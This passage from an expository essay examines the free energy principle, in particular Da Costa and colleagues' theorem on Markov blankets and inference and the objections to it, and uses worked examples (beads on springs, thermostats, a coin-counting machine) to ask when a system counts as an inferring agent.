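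Earlier versions of the theory made a stronger claim, that expected states move down the gradient of free energy. Aguilera and colleagues found that this claim confused two quantities. One is the *average flow*, which is the drift averaged over all the occasions when a given blanket state occurs. The other is the rate at which the expected state changes as the blanket state changes.

The system with coupling 0.5 shows the difference. With no solenoidal flow and Γ equal to half the identity, the drift of μ is −(μ + b/4). For any fixed b, the average of μ is −b/4, so the average drift is zero. But μ(b) changes constantly because b does.

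Aguilera and colleagues also give an example in which the two have opposite signs. An external variable y has drift −y + 1.2b, and b has drift −y − b. The system spirals in towards zero, and the expected value of y given b shrinks on average. But when b = 1, the average of y is about 0.05 and its average drift is about +1.15, which points away from zero. The average flow doesn't show the shrinkage because it leaves out how the blanket will move next.

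Friston and colleagues had already weakened their claim to say that the inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues think this is not enough. They compare it to saying that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which tells you little about what one organism will do, since that depends on its particular history.

The defenders accepted the mathematics. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, traced the confusion to an "unfortunate notational choice" in a 2020 paper by Thomas Parr, Da Costa and Friston, and argued that the principle never required the two quantities to be equal. They added that flows related by a linear map can share a resting point without following similar paths. For example, if every arrow in a flow points towards the origin, rotating each by a quarter turn produces a flow that circles the origin for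 ever.

Conor Heins, a co-author of the 2021 paper, agreed in *Particular flows and attracting sets* (2022) that internal states do not generally flow along free energy gradients. Even without solenoidal flow, internal states can move at a different speed than they would by descending free energy. In the system with coupling 0.5, descending free energy would give μ a drift of −5(μ + b/4), five times the actual drift, though both move μ toward −b/4.

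In their reply, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel defend the principle by weakening it, saying that it does not specify whether systems really minimise free energy or only tend towards its minimum. The objection does not affect Lemma 2.1 or the results about μ(b), since they use only the steady state. It does weaken the more ambitious claims in "Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes", especially that internal states can be seen as "continuously inferring" external ones and that free energy provides "a great deal" of information about expected trajectories. Aguilera and colleagues cite the paper's simulations as evidence that free energy captures the return from very surprising states but misses both the solenoidal flow and the behaviour near the steady state.

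### Steady states that are not Gaussian

For other smooth distributions, Da Costa and colleagues propose fitting a Gaussian at a peak of the steady-state density, with the same curvature there as the density. The curvature gives a Π, from which you can calculate σ and the beliefs as before. Statisticians call this kind of inference variational Laplace. You can also fit σ directly to data, as Friston and colleagues did for a simulated cluster of molecules, using a fifth-order polynomial to relate the internal molecules' electrochemical states to the external molecules' motion.

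The accuracy of the local approximation depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the steady state is an equal mixture of two Gaussians. Both have the same Π as the system with coupling 0.5, but η is centred on 3 in one and −3 in the other. The variable b is still an exact Markov blanket. If b = 2, η is equally likely to be near 2 or near −4, so its true average is −1. The Gaussian fitted at the upper peak has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, and misses the peak near −4 entirely. Its divergence from the posterior is still only about 0.69 nats, because this measure rises sharply when a belief includes improbable states but only slightly when it leaves out probable ones.

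The check for a Markov blanket also becomes local, because a zero in the fitted Π means only that η and μ do not interact at the chosen peak, whereas a blanket requires them to be independent given every blanket state. When the steady state is not Gaussian, the posterior's spread can also vary with b. If it does, a single fixed covariance is no longer exact, and an internal state would have to encode the uncertainty as well as the best estimate.

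## Judging whether the system is an inferring agent

An agent forms beliefs about its surroundings and also acts on them. To include action, Da Costa and colleagues split the blanket b into sensory states s, such as an animal's receptors, and active states a, such as its muscles. They then work out the average active and internal states for a given sensory state.

With the internal state at its average for the whole blanket, the divergence in the free energy is zero, and what remains is the surprisal of s, a and μ together. For a Gaussian steady state this is, apart from a constant, half of

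C = (s, a, μ) K (s, a, μ)ᵀ

K is the precision matrix of s, a and μ, so the steady state fully determines it. For a given s, the average active and internal states minimize C. Da Costa and colleagues interpret C as a penalty for deviating from a set point, here zero, and K as a controller's gains, which weight each deviation. They compare this to homeostasis, in which an organism keeps quantities such as its temperature within a preferred range.

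In the four-variable chain η–s–a–μ, averaging over η changes the precision entry for s from 2 to 1.5, and the cost is

C = 1.5s² + 2sa + 2a² + 2aμ + 2μ²

If s = 3, C reaches its minimum of 7.5 at a = −2 and μ = 1. If a and μ were both zero, C would be 13.5.

This minimum is the mean of a and μ given s. Calculating it doesn't require a synchronisation map, and this chain has none for the whole blanket. The formula for σ can still be applied, but it maps every internal state to 0. At s = 3, the belief therefore has mean 0 while the posterior has mean −1.5. The divergence is 2.25 nats, and no change in a or μ can reduce it. So the chain counts as a controller even though its internal state gives no information about the outside.

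"Control" also suggests that the action brings s back towards zero, which the calculation does not guarantee. Suppose Γ is half the identity and there is no solenoidal flow, so that the drift of s is −½(η + 2s + a). With s = 3 and η at its average of −1.5, the action that minimises the cost, a = −2, makes s fall at a rate of 1.25, which is slower than the rate of 2.25 with a = 0.

Solenoidal flow can reverse this effect without changing K. If Q_sa is −1 and Q_as is 1, the same action pushes s down at a rate of 3 instead of up at a rate of 1. So you can't tell from the steady state alone whether an action corrects a disturbance or merely tends to accompany it. In the paper's simulation, the active states seem to compensate for the sensory ones, and Da Costa and colleagues attribute this to solenoidal flow.

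### PID-like control

More than 90 per cent of controllers in engineered systems use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or a version without the derivative term. In a car's cruise control, the proportional term responds to how far the speed is from its target. The integral term responds to the error that has built up over time, for example on a long hill, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing.

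Da Costa and colleagues obtain something similar by writing the sensory state as a combination of a signal s₁, its integral s₀ and its derivative s₂:

s = f₀s₀ + f₁s₁ + f₂s₂

In the chain, the average action is −⅔s, so it becomes −⅔(f₀s₀ + f₁s₁ + f₂s₂), with a separate gain for each term.

This requires several assumptions. The first step is to express s as a function of a process whose future depends only on its present state. Mathematicians call this the stochastic realisation problem, and its theory is fairly complete only for Gaussian signals. The components of the process must also form a chain in which each drives the one before it, and the function must combine them linearly. Finally, s must be smooth enough to have a derivative, which it doesn't have in the diffusion examples above because white noise acts directly on it.

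Even then, the action responds only to the total, s. The decomposition of s fixes the ratios of the three gains, which an engineer designing a PID controller could choose separately. The result is better understood as a way of rewriting the average action than as evidence that the system keeps a running record of its errors. Da Costa and colleagues point to PID control in simple molecular systems and to its use in explaining how bacteria steer towards food, but the evidence in those cases comes from the molecular mechanism.

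### Beads on springs

Da Costa and colleagues treat the steady state as the agent's preferences or goal. After a disturbance, the system's states "look as if" they are working to restore it. The researchers do not define an agent, but suggest that the difference between simple systems and cognitive ones may lie in how structured their steady states are.

Even three tiny beads in a row between two walls still qualify. Four identical springs join the beads to each other and to the walls, and the surrounding water jostles them at random. In suitable units, and with the middle bead's displacement measured in the opposite direction from the others', their precision matrix is the one in the table at the start. The middle bead is a Markov blanket. The average position of the right bead determines the average position of the left one, so by the theorem the right bead appears to infer where the left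 bead is, and by symmetry the left bead appears to infer where the right one is.

Four beads and five springs reproduce the chain. If the second bead is 3 units from its resting place, the third is on average 2 units from its own and the fourth 1 unit, because each remaining spring takes up an equal part of the displacement. Apart from the sign convention, these two averages are the "optimal" action and internal state found above.

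Nobody would call the beads agents. Requiring more structure does not obviously exclude such systems. In a large lattice of beads, any closed shell separates the beads inside it from those outside, so the lattice contains blankets within blankets. Da Costa and colleagues mention nested blankets as one source of richer inference, but give no measure of structure that could serve as a threshold.

"Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes" also suggests extending the theory from inferring an external state to inferring its trajectory, including its velocity and higher rates of change. This would require internal states that carry information about motion, which would be an advance on the beads. But a satellite-navigation receiver can do this with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking moving objects, and the receiver has no goals of its own.

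A more promising addition is the requirement that the system maintain its own boundary. If a cell's metabolism stops, its membrane eventually breaks down, whereas removing the right bead leaves the middle one where it was. The 2021 theorem can't be used to distinguish these cases because it takes the partition and the steady state as given. An experimenter would have to interfere with the internal states and see whether the boundary survives.

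A system that an observer can describe as minimising free energy need not calculate free energy. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) proposes robots that do, using software that minimises free energy through many small local computations. Their designers could point to the part that represents a belief. For the beads, the inferential description adds no predictions to those of the spring equations.

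### Does everything have a blanket?

Vicente Raja and colleagues named this kind of worry in a 2021 paper, "The Markov blanket trick". The trick is that once somebody finds a blanket in a system's steady state, they can describe the system as inferring the causes of whatever disturbs it. Raja and colleagues also argued that the free energy principle doesn't apply to some interesting systems, because it requires a blanket and those systems have none. Their difficult cases included candle flames, whose boundaries constantly change. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, agrees that the principle is at its core a modelling method of the kind they describe, but rejects their conclusion about its scope.

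Ramstead replies that essentially all systems have blankets once they have enough variables. This relies on "soft" blankets, which allow internal and external states to remain slightly dependent given the blanket, and on a "blanket index" that measures this dependence and tends to zero as systems grow. Ramstead considers this proved, but Da Costa more cautiously calls the results "partial demonstrations". The argument by Heins and Da Costa assumed that most entries of Π are zero.

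If Ramstead is right, the principle applies to candle flames, but then having a blanket is almost no evidence that something is an agent. Raja and colleagues also argued that other methods could model the same systems, such as the maximum entropy principle, which selects the probability distribution that fits what is known while assuming as little else as possible. Ramstead answers that the two principles are equivalent, with one describing the system from the particle's point of view and the other from an outside observer's. This defends the mathematics well, but if every inferential model can be converted into an ordinary statistical one, a good fit to the data can't show that the system really infers anything.

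Bruineberg and colleagues made a related objection in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022). They distinguished "Pearl blankets", which express conditional independence within a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to mark the boundaries of things in the world. In the earlier example of two thermometers, the room's temperature is a Pearl blanket between them, but it isn't the boundary of either thermometer. They think researchers often move from the statistical claim to the physical one without justifying the step.

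Ramstead replies in *The empire strikes back* (2021) that both kinds of Markov blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and one dynamic. He also defends an instrumentalist reading of blankets as useful modelling tools. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz accept the distinction but see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries.

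A continuum is plausible, since a membrane is a better candidate for a real boundary than a room's temperature. But conditional independence alone can't determine where a blanket falls on that continuum, because Pearson's empty disks of chemicals had blankets at least as good as those of the spots. The instrumentalist reading avoids this difficulty by giving up the claim that blankets show where things begin and end. Ramstead and colleagues, who include Da Costa, take this view when they say that the principle is not a claim about what things "really are".

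### A test based on Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, test how a system's states change. They assign a belief to each state of a machine, along with a model of how the hidden causes h produce its inputs s. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires:

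ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / ψ(s | y)

Here ψ(h | y) is the belief about h that the machine has in state y, φ(s | h) is the model's probability of input s given h, and ψ(s | y) is the probability that the machine's belief assigns to s.

One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when the input is heads and down by one when it is tails. Suppose the model is of a coin that favours an unknown side by three to one. A count of 0 can then be read as even odds, a count of 1 as a 75 per cent probability that the coin favours heads, and a count of 2 as a 90 per cent probability. If the count is 2 and the next input is tails, the count returns to 1 and the probability to 75 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires.

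This test doesn't require a steady state or true beliefs. The counter's updates would still be consistent with the model if its input came from a fair coin. In the 2021 theorem, the beliefs come from the real statistics of the surroundings, so on average they are correct by construction. Virgo and colleagues see an advantage in separating consistent updating from correct beliefs, since a system that reasons well in one environment may be wrong in another.

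The beads would probably fail this test. If the same input can take a machine from one state to several others, all of those must carry the same belief. The belief can therefore never change in a finite machine where every input can lead from any state to any other. Virgo and colleagues prove this only for finite machines, but the water can also knock a bead from any position to any other. Unfortunately, an exact test would exclude noisy neurons for the same reason. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference, but they could not tell whether the beliefs in the 2021 paper satisfy such an equation.

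A machine without noise can also pass fairly easily. A counter can pass, though it is hardly more of an agent than a bead, and it may have several consistent interpretations. For example, a machine that counts heads and tails separately can be interpreted as estimating a coin's exact bias or as only deciding which side is more likely. Its internal dynamics don't determine which interpretation is right, though Virgo and colleagues leave open that its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might.

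They call such machines "reasoners" and reserve "agent" for systems whose interpretation also includes deliberate action, and possibly goals. Biehl and Virgo addressed action in a later paper, which interprets systems as solving decision problems in which they can observe the world only partly. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* cites that later paper.

### Systems that infer their own actions

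Da Costa and Friston have since tried to separate agents from simpler things by adding conditions to the theory. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* calls a "particle" (a thing with a blanket over paths) "inert" if it has no active states. Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors say that nobody could observe whether an inert particle infers anything, because its internal states never affect anything outside it. They use this to rule out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. They also call internal dynamics unmeasurable, which seems to conflict with the 2021 paper's suggestion to record an organism's neural activity.

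When random noise on an active particle's own states is negligible, its most likely behaviour minimises an *expected free energy*, which is the expected improbability of its sensations minus the expected information gain about its surroundings. The particle therefore looks as if it seeks both familiar sensations and new information. Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors compare the simplest such behaviour to a thermostat's.

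Only "strange" particles, whose active states do not directly influence their internal states, are said to plan. Such a particle can learn about its actions only through their effects on its senses, so its internal states encode beliefs about those actions as well as about the outside. In one example, a fish believes that the water carries it towards food, and its movements make the belief come true.

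An ordinary thermostat also has this wiring. Its heater affects its controller only by warming the room, which changes the sensor's reading. If noise inside the device is negligible and the controller's history preserves the sensor's history, the thermostat meets the rest of the definition. The thermostat differs from a planner in how far ahead it looks, and Friston, Da Costa and their co-authors say they are "deliberately vague" about that.

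In *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024) add another level by dividing the internal states into a higher and a lower part. The higher part influences the lower part directly but receives information back only through the senses. It then encodes beliefs about the lower part, which encodes beliefs about the world. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith call this metacognition, and compare it to a person who suddenly can't taste coffee and wonders what is wrong.

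They classify all the other particles as "cognitive" because these hold beliefs about the world. This standard is very easy to meet, since "belief" means only a probability density. A heating controller that uses a slow average of the temperature to adjust a faster switch would have the connections required for metacognition.

In his thesis, Da Costa says of the 2021 result only that a thing with a steady state "can be interpreted as being adaptive". He presents the free energy principle as a narrower theory that restricts which states may influence which and is more specific to living things. He adds that much work remains before it describes only the human brain. None of these later works gives a condition that a system must meet to count as an agent rather than merely look like one.
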